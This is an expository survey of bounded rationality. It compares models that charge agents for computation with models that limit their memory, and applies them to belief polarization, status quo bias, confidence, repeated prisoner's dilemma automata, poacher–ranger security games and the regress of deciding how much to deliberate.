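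This example is based on a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, who surveyed 151 students and selected 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment. Each participant read two invented studies, one finding that capital punishment deters murder and one finding that it does not, with criticisms of both. Participants then rated the change in their attitudes on a scale from −8 to 8. On average, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favor, and opponents 1.7 points further against.

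Neither model fully explains these reports. A charged agent and Wilson's automaton can both ignore the unfavorable study, but neither ever moves toward H because of a low signal. Supporters reported moving 0.7 points further in favor after reading the study's details and the criticisms of it.

The experiment is also weaker evidence of polarization than its fame suggests, because the participants judged their own change of mind. Later replications found similar self-reported shifts, in one case nearly twice as large, but those that measured attitudes before and after the reading did not find that the groups moved apart overall. When researchers randomly assigned people different mixtures of studies, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao distinguished people who went from a moderate view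 to an extreme one from people who formed a view after having none. They concluded that mixed evidence sometimes makes moderate views extreme, but not often. Both models are compatible with this, since Anna and Ben usually end up agreeing.

### First impressions and last impressions

The order of signals can also affect an agent with limited memory even when it takes in every signal. If Wilson's five-state automaton starts in the middle state and receives two high signals and then two low ones, it reaches the top state and probably stays there. If the low signals come first, it probably finishes in the bottom state. A Bayesian would finish at even odds in both cases.

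Wilson proves that over long sequences this effect reverses. The automaton occasionally leaves an end state, so the first few signals eventually lose their influence, but the last few still matter. If the exit probability is 0.01 and the automaton is in its bottom state after thousands of signals, ten high signals at the end will move it out of that state about one time in ten, however long the sequence was. Wilson compares this with how people remember recent events most vividly while older information fades.

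A charged agent that has stopped reading keeps its first conclusion however much evidence arrives later, so it does not show this bias toward recent evidence.

### Overconfidence and underconfidence

The models also differ in how confident the agent becomes. The next table gives the probability of H after an unbroken run of high signals with ρ = 0.7. The charged agent stops at a lead of 4. Wilson's automaton has five memory states, starts in the middle one and has a very small η.

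| High signals available | Bayesian who reads all | Charged agent | Five memory states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.845 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.967 |
| 4 | 0.967 | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| 6 | 0.994 | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| 10 | 0.9998 | 0.967 | 0.967 |

The automaton is overconfident after one or two signals because each step up the line changes its odds as if two high signals had arrived. That change is right on average over a long run, when the agent could have reached the state in many ways, but it is too large just after the start. After many high signals in a row, the automaton is underconfident because no memory state represents a probability above 0.967. Wilson proves that when η is small enough, an automaton with *N* memory states is almost always overconfident if one side leads by fewer than *N* − 1 signals, and always underconfident if one side leads by more than that.

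The agent that is penalized for reading signals has the same beliefs as the Bayesian until it stops reading. After that, it is less confident in its answer than the Bayesian if the unread signals support that answer, and more confident if enough of them count against it.

Wilson connects her result with a pattern that the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky described. People in experiments tended to draw overly cautious conclusions from large samples, while researchers drew overly bold conclusions from small ones. Difficulty had a similar effect. People who tried to tell European from American handwriting were far too confident, although they were right only 51 percent of the time, while people were often underconfident on easy questions. This fits the model if each signal in a hard task carries little information.

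Wilson's automaton also treats unequal signals too much alike. In the earlier example with four signals, the strong signal for H multiplies a Bayesian's odds by 9 and the strong signal for L divides them by 4, but each step of the automaton changes the odds by a factor of about 36 in either direction. It overreacts to the signal for H by a factor of about 4 and to the less informative signal for L by about 9.

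### Neglect of weak evidence

When η is small, Wilson's automaton keeps its few memory states informative by reacting only to the strongest signal for each hypothesis. Twenty weaker signals that each multiply a Bayesian's odds by 1.25 would together multiply them by about 87, but the automaton would stay in the same memory state, even though reading signals carries no penalty.

An agent charged for each signal neglects weak evidence for a different reason. If the charge is 0.01 per signal, the agent gains nothing from a source with an accuracy of 0.51. One signal raises its chance of being right from 0.50 to 0.51, which only offsets the charge. Reading until one side leads by 2 is worse, because it takes about four signals on average and raises the chance only to 0.52. The agent therefore ignores a source that could eventually make it almost certain. But if it has already read a weak signal,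 for example because it could not tell the signal's strength in advance, it gives that signal full weight.

### Keeping the current option

Status quo bias is the tendency to keep what one already has. Halpern and Pass model it with an agent that has to use computational resources to analyze any option before choosing it, except its current option, which it knows from experience.

For example, suppose an employer adds a health plan. The old plan is worth 80 to everyone, the new one is equally likely to be worth 70 or 100 to each person, and analyzing a plan reduces an employee's payoff by 12. A current member who analyzes the new plan will switch if it is worth 100 and otherwise keep the old one, for an average of 90 − 12 = 78. She does better to keep the old plan without analyzing the new one, which gives her 80. A new employee must analyze at least one plan before she can enroll. Analyzing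 the old plan gives her 80 − 12 = 68, the new one 85 − 12 = 73 on average, and both 90 − 24 = 66 on average, so she analyzes the new plan and joins it. The two employees choose different plans even though they have the same preferences and beliefs.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, found a substantial status quo bias in faculty members' choices of health and retirement plans. According to *Status quo bias*, an online reference entry, one plan with better premiums and deductibles grew more popular among new employees, but a much smaller share of existing employees had it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also ran experiments with hypothetical decisions. *Revisiting status quo bias* reports two preregistered replications, with 311 and 316 participants in the United States, that found strong support for the bias in three of four scenarios.

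Saving effort is a more plausible explanation for the health plan choices than for the scenario choices. Comparing real insurance policies takes hours, but an imaginary choice described briefly takes little effort to think through. Loss aversion, the tendency to mind losses more than one values equal gains, could also explain the choices in both settings.

A limit on thinking time does not produce the bias in the same way. If analyzing the new plan takes an hour and the member has a free hour that she can use for nothing else, she will analyze it. Wilson lists "stickiness" among the behaviors that her published model explains, but her agent sticks to an answer because of the evidence it has received, whereas the member in Halpern and Pass's model keeps her current plan because she has not analyzed the new one.

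### Can a cost function explain anything?

Halpern and Pass do not specify the complexity function, so a theorist can choose what to penalize after seeing the behavior. An agent penalized for reading each new signal shows a first-impressions bias, while one penalized for keeping old signals in memory can show the opposite bias. Finding either bias in an experiment is therefore weak evidence for the general idea that agents face a penalty for computation.

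Samuelson and Zeckhauser sometimes found a stronger status quo bias when there were more alternatives. A cost for each plan analyzed cannot produce this effect, because an agent can always ignore the extra plans. Halpern and Pass therefore add a set-up cost that rises with the number of options. Suppose the current member now pays 2 for every new plan on offer before she can start, plus 6 for each plan she analyzes. With one new plan, analyzing it gives her 90 − 2 − 6 = 82, so she analyzes it. With five new plans, whose values are independent, her best approach if she looks is to analyze them one at a time until she finds one worth 100. That gives her 87.75 on average before the set-up cost of 10 and 77.75 after it, so she keeps her current plan without looking. This explanation is plausible, but Halpern and Pass could have left out the set-up cost if the experiments had shown the reverse.

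Halpern and colleagues reply that experiments can presumably test the complexity function. I think this is right if the researcher estimates the cost in one condition and holds it fixed in the next. Suppose a person stops at a lead of 4 when ρ is 0.7 and the prize is 1. If she is running the best program, each signal must cost her between about 0.0066 and 0.0137. If the prize rises to 10 and the cost stays the same, she should wait for a lead of 7, or of 6 if her cost is at the very top of that range, so stopping at 4 again would contradict the model.

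*Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (Zhou, Nagy and colleagues, 2026) makes a prediction of this kind with a much richer model. The researchers asked 96 people to learn and recall parts of five melodies and then to predict how each would continue. Their model represents a melody as a short program. It penalizes longer programs and limits how many candidates a learner can try and how far back the learner can revise. Of the five models compared, it best explained recall for 53 of the participants. With settings estimated from each person's recall, it also predicted the continuations much better than a simple statistical baseline, but predicted and actual error rates were only weakly correlated across people (0.23). The experiment shows how to test a model with several adjustable settings on data that weren't used to estimate them, though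 it doesn't test the biases in this section.

### Separating goals from limits

Even with a correct model, we may not be able to tell why someone stops. A person who gives up on a puzzle after a few attempts may find thinking hard, or may not care about the puzzle. A person who values a right answer at 1 and loses 0.01 per signal behaves exactly like a person who values it at 2 and loses 0.02. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), which studies when people and AI systems stop working on puzzles, similarly argues that an explanation of why solvers stop has to cover what they want as well as how burdensome they find the effort, because two solvers can expect the same improvement from another step but value it differently.

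Different limits can also produce the same behavior. *More Than Irrational* (2025) develops a general model of agents with bounded memory, and contrasts it with earlier work in which people remember everything perfectly but misunderstand their environment. A commuter who keeps taking a road that has become slow may have forgotten the recent delays, or she may remember them all and wrongly believe they were exceptional.

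Offering money prizes helps with the first problem. If the researcher varies the prize and knows how much the person values it, the stopping point gives a cost per signal in money. For the second, researchers can simulate people whose limits they know and check whether their method recovers those limits. When Zhou and colleagues did this, 76 percent of the simulated people their method assigned to the preferred model had come from that model. For its closest rival, the figure was only 55 percent. They also found that people with larger estimated memories tended to have smaller estimated search budgets. They read this as a trade-off between memory and computation, though errors in separating the two could produce a similar correlation.

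### Polarization without any limits

Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp pointed out in 2014 that Bayesians with unlimited memory and computation can polarize too, if they disagree about something besides whether H or L is true that affects what the evidence means. If that is the only question and they agree on how likely each signal is in each state, they cannot polarize, because every signal multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor.

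Suppose a company denies that its product is faulty. Anna and Ben agree that a candid company denies 80 percent of false rumors and 20 percent of true ones, and that an evasive company does the reverse. Anna is 90 percent sure that this company is candid, and Ben is 90 percent sure that it is evasive. Before the denial, Anna puts the probability of a fault at 0.40 and Ben puts it at 0.60. After the denial, both apply Bayes' rule correctly, and Anna's probability falls to 0.19 while Ben's rises to 0.81.

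Distrust of the researchers could explain why supporters of capital punishment moved further in favor after reading a study against it. The bounded models could not account for this shift. A reader who distrusts the researchers may take a weak study as a sign that they had no stronger evidence. Polarization in political arguments is therefore poor evidence that people have limited memory or that thinking takes effort, because the participants nearly always disagree about which sources to trust as well.

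An experimenter can rule out this explanation by using signals whose accuracy everyone knows, such as balls drawn from an urn with a stated mixture of colors. Unlimited Bayesians would then all update in the same direction after each draw, and the order of the draws would not affect their final beliefs. If people's beliefs still diverged, or still depended on the order, some kind of limit would be a better explanation.

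### Telling a price from a limit

Urn experiments could also distinguish the charging approach from the limiting approach. These are the predictions for an agent that pays a constant price per signal and for one with a fixed number of memory states and a small η:

| Change in the experiment | Price per signal | Fixed memory |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the prize for a right answer | reads more and is right more often | accuracy stays the same |
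| Make the agent read every signal | order stops mattering | order still matters |
| Ask for a probability after one signal | gives the Bayesian answer | gives too extreme an answer |
| Make the sequence much longer | keeps its first conclusion | recent signals come to matter more than early ones |
| Remove the strong signals | still ignores signals not worth reading | starts to use the weak signals |

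There is good evidence on how prizes affect accuracy. In *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026) derive a test for any model in which a person chooses freely among a fixed set of ways to learn. If a person's choices show that they learned more accurately for a high prize, they could have learned the same way for a low prize and should have done so. For the experiments they examine, a fixed limit therefore implies the same accuracy at every prize.

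In one of these experiments, people saw 100 balls and had to say whether 49 or 51 were red. A right answer raised their chance of winning a cash prize by 5, 40, 70 or 95 percentage points. People were right about 67 percent of the time at the lowest reward and about 71, 72 and 75 percent at the others. At the lowest reward they earned 3.34 points on average, but they would have earned 3.55 with the accuracy they showed at the next reward. Caplin and colleagues found that the fixed-limit model also clearly failed when people had to identify the most common shape or count balls, but they found no strong evidence against it when people had to judge an angle. People may have reached their limit on the angle task even for a small reward, or improving further may have taken more effort than the prizes were worth.

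*Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) describes an experiment that varies the task instead of the prize. Participants see a display of several colors and choose which of two is more common. If one of the two is always the most common color in the display, they only need to notice that color. The researchers added trials in which neither option was the most common color, so participants also needed to know about the others. Someone who had simplified the display only because the task allowed it should now take in more detail, whereas someone already at a fixed limit could not.

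The results on prizes suggest that the effort of reading the evidence, rather than a fixed limit, explains people's errors in most of these visual tasks. They don't count against Wilson's model, because the evidence was on a screen, where people could improve their answers by looking longer or more carefully and had little to remember. To test a limit on memory, an experimenter would have to show the signals one at a time, make sure that people attended to each, and end the sequence without warning. If the order of the signals still affected people's answers and a larger prize didn't make them more accurate, the effort of reading could not be the explanation.

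## Games between agents with limited computation

In a game, unlike in most of the problems so far, an agent's best program depends on the programs the other players run, so their limits matter too. Neyman and Rubinstein, whose papers began the limiting and charging approaches respectively, both studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Neyman found that a limit on memory can make cooperation possible. Rubinstein charged players for memory instead, and found that even a tiny charge can prevent cooperation.

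### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Halpern and Pass use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | −5, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, −5 | −3, −3 |

Defecting gives a player a payoff 2 higher than cooperating, whatever the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. The only one here is for both to defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

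Repeating the game a fixed number of times doesn't help. Suppose both players know there will be 100 rounds. In round 100 there are no later rounds to affect, so both defect. Since nothing they do in round 99 can change that, they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies back to round 1. Each player ends up with −300 instead of the 300 each would have earned if both had cooperated throughout. People in experiments often cooperate, and Halpern and Pass find it hard to call them irrational when they do so much better than players who always defect.

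### Too few states to count the rounds

The backward argument requires players who can tell when they are in the last round. Tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, needs two memory states. The best reply to it is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which earns 2 extra points.

An automaton needs 100 states to do this. While the other player keeps cooperating, it receives the same input every round, so its current state alone determines the next one. With fewer than 100 states, it must return to an earlier state by round 100 and then repeat the same loop, so its move in round 100 is one it has already made. If it defects in the last round, it has therefore also defected earlier, and tit for tat has punished it. An early defection gains 2 points but loses at least 6 in the next round, so even with the 2 points from the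 last round, the automaton is at least 4 points worse off. Both players playing tit for tat is therefore an equilibrium if each may use between 2 and 99 states.

The theorem in Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) also covers automata with more than enough states to count the rounds. For any whole number *k*, if the number of rounds *T* is large enough and both players' limits on states lie between *T*^(1/*k*) and *T*^*k*, some equilibrium gives each player an average payoff within 1/*k* of the payoff from mutual cooperation. If a million rounds is enough for *k* = 3, the limits can be anywhere from 100 to 10¹⁸ states.

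The equilibrium keeps such large automata from counting rounds by requiring them to remember something else. Halpern and Pass describe this as a short phase of random moves that the players have to keep in memory. As a rough illustration, suppose a game of 1,000 rounds opens with ten random moves by each player. In every later block of 96 rounds, each player must repeat the other's ten opening moves and cooperate the rest of the time. There are 1,024 possible openings, and each needs its own 96 states, so a player needs about 98,000 states in total. Suppose the limit on states is just high enough for this. To count to the last round after one particular opening, a player needs about 900 more states and can free them only by neglecting about nine other openings. Counting gains the player 2 points after that one opening but loses far more after the neglected ones, because the other player defects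 for the rest of the game after a mistake. A full proof must also show that players have no reason to prefer some opening moves to others.

According to Neyman's survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, *On complexity as bounded rationality* (Yannakakis and Papadimitriou, 1994) extended the result to limits that grow faster than any power of *T*, as long as the smaller limit grows more slowly than exponentially. Limits that grow exponentially can bring back constant defection. An automaton with 2^*T* − 1 states can have a separate state for every sequence of moves the other player might have made, so it can carry out any strategy. For 100 rounds, that is about 10³⁰ states.

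These theorems show only that cooperation is possible. Two automata that always defect are still in equilibrium, and a later paper, *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, shows that under similar limits the equilibria cover nearly every feasible payoff that gives each player at least what they can guarantee themselves. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* also objects that equilibria which exhaust the automaton in this way collapse if there is any noise. In the illustration, one misread move in the opening would start the punishment. Halpern and Pass also doubt that such complicated strategies explain why people cooperate.

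### Paying for threats that nobody carries out

In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) studied a game with no last round. In each round, both players get 2 if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Players prefer the automaton with the higher average payoff, however many states it has, and choose the one with fewer states only when payoffs are equal.

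If the players didn't mind using more states, they could sustain cooperation with the "grim" strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. It has one state for cooperating and one for punishing. But when both players use it, neither enters the punishing state, so each prefers to drop it. The remaining automaton always cooperates, and the best reply to that is to defect. Tit for tat fails for the same reason. Rubinstein compares the loss of the unused state to institutions and abilities that decay when people don't use them.

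A threat can survive only if the players also use its states in the normal course of play. The following automaton does this:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Give | cooperate | Take |
| Take | defect | Give if the other player cooperated, otherwise Take |

If one player starts in Give and the other in Take, they alternate between earning 3 and −1, so each averages 1. A player who refuses to give gets 0 from then on, because the other player stays in Take. Either player would earn less with a one-state automaton, which would average 0.5 by always cooperating or 0 by always defecting.

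Rubinstein proves that in every solution the two players change their actions at the same times. In the prisoner's dilemma, he shows, the average payoffs are either 0 for both players or both positive with a sum of 2, so the players cannot each get the cooperative payoff of 2. That impossibility depends partly on his requirement that no player wants to change automata during the game. If players chose their automata once and for all, they could defect first, which would use the punishing state, and then cooperate. Rubinstein's requirement excludes this because both players would drop the punishing state after the opening.

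The size of the charge also matters. Hernández and Solan (2018), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, deduct a real amount for each state, let players choose their automata at random, and let the charge shrink toward zero. In two-player games, a feasible pair of payoffs is a limit of equilibrium payoffs if each player gets more than the lowest payoff the other can hold them to with a single fixed action. In these equilibria, the players punish each other once, go through a long sequence of meaningless moves, and then settle into the pattern that yields the target payoffs. That pattern reuses some states from the meaningless phase, but neither player knows which ones the other reuses, so neither can safely exploit them. In Rubinstein's model, a player could deviate with an enormous automaton for a tiny gain, but here the deduction for the extra states would exceed that gain.

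A charge for memory can even support cooperation if it applies to counting rounds instead of to threats. Halpern and Pass return to a game with a known last round and assume that each player receives the other's last move as an input, so tit for tat needs no memory of its own. Defecting only in the last round requires a player to track the round number. With *N* rounds and a discount factor δ, which makes a payoff in round *m* worth δ^*m* times as much, that defection gains 2δ^*N*. If *N* is above 2, δ is between 0.5 and 1, and the charge for memory is at least 2δ^*N*, both players using tit for tat is an equilibrium. With δ = 0.9, the charge has to be about 0.70 for 10 rounds but only 0.00005 for 100.

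Halpern and Pass suggest testing this by showing players a counter of the remaining rounds, like the lap counters competitive swimmers use. If players then cooperate less, remembering the round number probably took effort.

### A game with no equilibrium

Tit for tat with a memory charge is an example of what Halpern and Pass call a machine game, which extends the single-agent charging model to several players. Each player chooses a Turing machine, and a player's utility can depend on everyone's inputs, actions and complexity. For example, a player might care only about having a machine that runs faster than a rival's.

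Standard games with finitely many players and actions always have a Nash equilibrium if players may choose at random, but machine games may have none. In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and in the usual equilibrium both players choose each action with probability one third. Suppose that a player loses 1 point for using a program that always plays the same action and 2 points for using one that randomises. If both randomise, each has an expected score of 0 − 2 = −2, and either could raise this to −1 by always playing rock. Against any opponent, randomising scores no more on average than the best single action, and it loses the extra point, so neither player would randomise in an equilibrium. But if one always plays rock, the other should always play paper, and then the first should switch to scissors, and so on without end.

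In rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium can fail to exist even if randomizing does not itself lower a player's payoff. Suppose the first 10,000 steps of computation leave the payoff unchanged and later steps reduce it. A program can toss a coin twice and play rock after two heads, paper after a head and a tail, and scissors after a tail and a head. After two tails it tries again. This gives each move a probability of exactly one third, but there is no limit on how long it may take. A program that must stop after *n* tosses can only produce probabilities that are multiples of 1/2ⁿ, so it cannot play each move with probability exactly one third.

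The failure hardly matters in this second version, because a program that gives up after 10,000 tails in a row and plays rock is so close to uniform that its opponent could gain almost nothing by exploiting it. The failure in the first version also matters less if the charge is small. When the charge for randomising is only 0.01 more than the charge for playing a fixed action, a player gains at most 0.01 by abandoning the uniform mixture.

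Halpern and Pass restore an equilibrium by letting players choose at random, without penalty, among finitely many deterministic machines. The game must also have finitely many inputs and computable probabilities and utilities. The time spent on coin tosses must carry no penalty either, or the problem of generating a probability of one third returns.

Players may not need true randomness. Halpern and Pass cite a study by Walker and Wooders in which professional tennis players switched the side of their serve too often for the choices to be random. They suggest that this can be an equilibrium if randomising better would take some of the server's concentration, and if working out the pattern would take the receiver more effort than it was worth. In their formal version, the server uses a pseudorandom generator to stretch a few random bits into a long sequence that no opponent with limited computing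 time can predict much better than by guessing. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) describes another way to use less randomness, an algorithm by Kalyanaraman and Umans that lets a player reuse randomness from one round to the next in some repeated games.

### When the best reply is hard to find

In an equilibrium, each player uses a best reply, but finding that reply can take far more computation than running the opponent's strategy. Chen, Tang and Wang (2017) prove in *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* that when the opponent's running time grows only polynomially with the number of rounds, deciding whether any reply can earn a given total is NP-complete. So no efficient method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

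Their proof builds an opponent from the puzzle of finding values that make a logical formula true. Suppose the formula has 100 variables, each either true or false. The opponent reads the player's first 100 moves as values for the variables, with "cooperate" for true and "defect" for false. If those values make the formula true, the opponent cooperates from then on. Otherwise it always defects. In Chen and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player scores 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 1 when both defect. Over 1,000 further rounds, a player who solves the puzzle can therefore score 5,000, while one who fails can score at most 1,000. The opponent only has to check one set of values, but the player may have to search through 2¹⁰⁰ of them to find the right moves, which are then easy to store and play.

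Memory limits have a similar effect. Chen and Tang (2015), in an earlier abstract with the same title, consider opponents that keep a fixed number of bits and update them after each move. They show that, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no fixed multiple of such an opponent's memory is always enough to play a best reply.

These are worst-case results. The best reply to tit for tat is easy to find, and the proofs don't show that it is hard to find for the opponents an agent is likely to meet. But limits on computation can also create new equilibria. Suppose a player punishes every defection unless the other player's moves spell out the factors of ever larger numbers. An opponent with unlimited computation would factor the numbers and defect without being punished. An opponent without the time to factor them does better to cooperate, so the strategy is safe against it.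 Chen and Tang prove that when one time limit is sufficiently higher than another, each limit allows equilibria that the other does not.

### Poachers and rangers

*Strategic Play By Resource-Bounded Agents in Security Games* (Liu and Halpern, 2023) compares automata with people in a game between a poacher and a ranger. Both know the probability *d*ᵢ that a rhino is at site *i*, and each chooses one site per round. If they choose the same site, the poacher loses 1. Otherwise, he gains 1 if there is a rhino at his site, so his expected gain is *d*ᵢ. The ranger's payoff is the negative of the poacher's.

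The game has a single equilibrium, in which the poacher, surprisingly, goes most often to the site with the fewest rhinos. With four sites and probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the ranger visits them about 8, 21, 31 and 39 percent of the time, which makes every site worth about 0.10 to the poacher. The poacher visits them about 31, 26, 23 and 20 percent of the time. People in such situations often do the opposite and match probabilities, which here means visiting the sites 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of the time.

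Liu and Halpern's automaton remembers up to *M* of the other player's visits and goes to the site that looks best given how often the other player visited each one. When its memory is full, each new visit replaces an old one chosen at random. It stores only the number of remembered visits to each site, so with four sites and *M* = 10 there are 1,001 possible memories. If it also stored their order, there would be about a million. In another version, the poacher's automaton counts a visit by the ranger twice if the ranger caught the poacher on that visit.

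With *M* = 1,000, play came close to the equilibrium. With *M* = 10, the poacher came much closer to matching probabilities, even though it always chose the best reply to what it remembered. A small sample of the ranger's visits often makes several sites look less guarded than they are. When two sites look equally guarded, the poacher does better to choose the one with more rhinos, so errors in the sample push it toward the richer sites.

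Giving captures extra weight raised the poacher's payoff. When both players had *M* = 1,000, he earned 0.098 per round if all visits counted equally, 0.165 if captures counted twice as much and 0.205 if they counted five times as much. The ranger's automaton tends to return to a site where she has just caught him, and the extra weight keeps him away from it.

This advantage depends on how the ranger plays. When she played her equilibrium strategy or matched the rhino probabilities, all the poacher's strategies did about equally well. A ranger who knew that the poacher matched probabilities could do much better by always guarding the richest site, which would leave him with an average of −0.12. Matching is therefore reasonable against some bounded opponents, but not a safe general rule.

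In the experiment, 94 people recruited online played the poacher in two games of 100 rounds each, against an automaton with *M* = 100. They received $1 plus 10 cents a point. Liu and Halpern grouped them by their choices in the last 25 rounds. One group visited all sites equally often or stuck to one, perhaps to finish quickly. Another visited sites roughly in proportion to the rhino probabilities, and a third seemed to respond to a ranger who did the same. Most people tended to match the probabilities. An automaton with *M* = 2 and double weight for captures came closest to the matching group, and one with *M* = 10 and equal weights came closest to the third.

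The automata were less successful at predicting how people moved from round to round. This table shows how often the poacher returned to the same site:

| Poacher | After capture | After finding nothing | After catching a rhino |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | 38% | 49% |
| *M* = 2, captures count double | 0% | 74% | 87% |
| *M* = 10, equal weights | 43% | 85% | 92% |

Liu and Halpern point out that both people and automata were most likely to return to a site after a success and least likely to return after a capture. But people were almost as likely to return after a capture as after finding nothing, and they switched sites much more often than the automata after a success. The first automaton never returns after a capture because the double entry fills its memory. Someone who ignored the ranger and chose sites in proportion to their rhinos would also match probabilities, so the overall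 frequencies are weak evidence that people use this kind of memory.

### When a limit helps its owner

A limit on an agent's programs can improve its best result in a game, because the other player responds to the limit, but never when the agent faces only nature. Suppose that in the 100-round prisoner's dilemma with the first table of payoffs, one player may use at most 50 states, the other has no limit, and both know this. In one equilibrium, the limited player uses tit for tat, and the other cooperates for 99 rounds and then defects. The limited player earns 99 × 3 − 5 = 292 and the other earns 302. If neither had a limit, each would earn −300.

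The limited player would gain 4 points by defecting in rounds 99 and 100. But with 50 states it cannot defect that late without also defecting earlier, which would lose it more points than it gained. The other player therefore has no reason to defect first. An unlimited player could promise to use tit for tat to the end, but the promise would not be credible. Halpern and Pass describe the same pair of strategies for a game in which using memory lowers only one player's payoff.

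The memory limit helps sustain cooperation only if the other player knows about it and the limited player cannot get around it. If the limited player could secretly add memory, a partner who suspected this would defect in round 98, and the argument for defecting in every round would apply again. Even a known limit does not guarantee cooperation, since constant defection remains an equilibrium.

In a game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, such as the poaching game, a limit cannot raise the payoff that the limited player can guarantee. This is consistent with the success of poachers who had small memories, because a poacher with more memory could have run the same program. How much a limit hurts depends on the opponent's memory. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player with 100 memory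 states can choose a random sequence of 100 moves and repeat it. An opponent who learned the sequence would win every later round, but would have to distinguish among 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences to learn it. Neyman's survey gives a general theorem by Elchanan Ben-Porath that, in the long run, a player with more memory gains almost nothing from it unless the advantage is exponential.

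## The cost of finding the right algorithm

The comparisons of programs so far leave out the work of comparing them. Choosing a program is itself a computation, and often a harder one than the problem the program has to solve. If this computation also counts against the agent's limits on time and memory, the agent has to decide how much of it to do, and then how much computation to use in making that decision. Savage suspected in 1954 that treating calculation as an act to be decided on would lead to "fruitless and endless regression".

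### The regress

In an earlier example, three programs had net scores of 59, 75 and 70 after the agent lost a point for each second of running time. Suppose the agent knows these scores but not which program has which. If it picks at random, it scores 68 on average. Testing the programs to find the best one takes 10 seconds, which reduces the score to 65. The agent should therefore pick at random, but it has to calculate to find this out. If the calculation takes 2 seconds, its average score falls to 66, and it would have done better to pick at random without calculating. To know that in advance, it would have needed another calculation.

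Conlisk, in *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996), calls the original problem *P* and uses *F* for the operation of adding the cost of deliberation to a problem. *F*(*P*) is the problem of deciding how much effort to spend on *P*, *F*²(*P*) is the problem of deciding how much to spend on that decision, and so on. Conlisk found only three papers that discussed this regress in any detail. He advised economists to stop at *F*(*P*), because the later problems seem too convoluted to describe anyone's behavior.

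Most models in this field stop there and assume that the agent solves *F*(*P*) perfectly. Conlisk asks why an agent that cannot solve *P* should be able to solve *F*(*P*), which is often more complicated. One defense is that the agent learns the right amount of effort from experience. For this to work, the agent must face a series of problems that stay hard enough for deliberation to matter, the best amount of effort must be the same for all of them, and the agent must converge on it. Conlisk considers these conditions delicate. He concludes that a modeler may have to defend the assumption as a convenient compromise that is still a big improvement on ignoring deliberation costs.

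### Lipman's fixed point

In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) tried to show that the regress ends. In his example, a person can take $100 or an option that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. She knows the rule but not whether the number is prime, so she considers both possible. One of the two is an impossible state of the kind Halpern and Pass use.

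At first her options are the two actions, which form the set *D*₀. Lipman then adds every procedure for reducing her uncertainty, such as running a primality test and acting on the result, to get a larger set, *D*₁. She may also be unsure about these procedures, such as how long the test will take, so he adds states to represent that uncertainty. The new states allow new procedures, such as consulting a book of algorithms before choosing a test, and adding these gives *D*₂. Lipman looks for a fixed point, a set of options that already includes every available way to reduce her uncertainty about the options in it.

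The sequence *D*₀, *D*₁, *D*₂, … does not usually lead to a fixed point. A procedure can begin with a computation about the actions, follow it with one that first becomes possible at the next level, and continue up the levels this way without end. Although each step belongs to some level, no level contains the whole procedure, so the union of all the levels doesn't contain it either. Lipman therefore starts again from the union and keeps adding levels beyond the first infinite sequence. He proves that a long enough sequence of this kind always reaches a fixed point, provided that there is some limit, possibly infinite, on how many aspects of the agent's uncertainty one computation can depend on.

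The ordinary sequence is enough if that limit is finite, each computation has finitely many possible results, and the number of steps is bounded. A procedure can then use only finitely many different computations, so they all appear by some finite level.

Lipman assumes that, at the fixed point, the agent chooses the option she believes is best. He argues that this assumption adds nothing to the model, because an agent who believed one option was best would have no reason to choose another. She does not have to work through the sequence herself, since the theorist uses it only to find a complete description of her problem. In this sense, Savage's attempt to account for the effort of thinking need not end in paradox.

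Lipman's proof shows only that a theorist can consistently assume that an agent chooses the optimal procedure given her own beliefs. It does not show that the procedure is actually good, as bounded optimality requires, because Lipman takes the agent's beliefs about her options as given. Someone who wrongly believes that tossing a coin is the best way to choose a surgeon satisfies the theorem by tossing a coin. The proof also does not show how to construct the fixed point.

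Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, also doubts that problems far along the sequence are very relevant to the ones bounded agents face, because each level is harder to solve than the last and the extra benefit soon becomes small. Lipman can reply that only the theorist works through the levels, but his model still gives the agent an opinion about every option at the fixed point.

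### How hard it is to plan one's thinking

An agent that tried to solve *F*(*P*) could face a very hard problem. Conitzer and Sandholm study three simple versions of this problem in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003).

In one problem, a newspaper company has until 5 a.m. to improve the delivery routes in three cities, and it knows exactly how much it would save by spending a given amount of time on each. With five hours, the most it can save is 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 by spending all of them on the third city, so the company can't find the best six-hour plan by adding an hour to the best five-hour plan. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this kind of problem is NP-complete, even though it involves no uncertainty.

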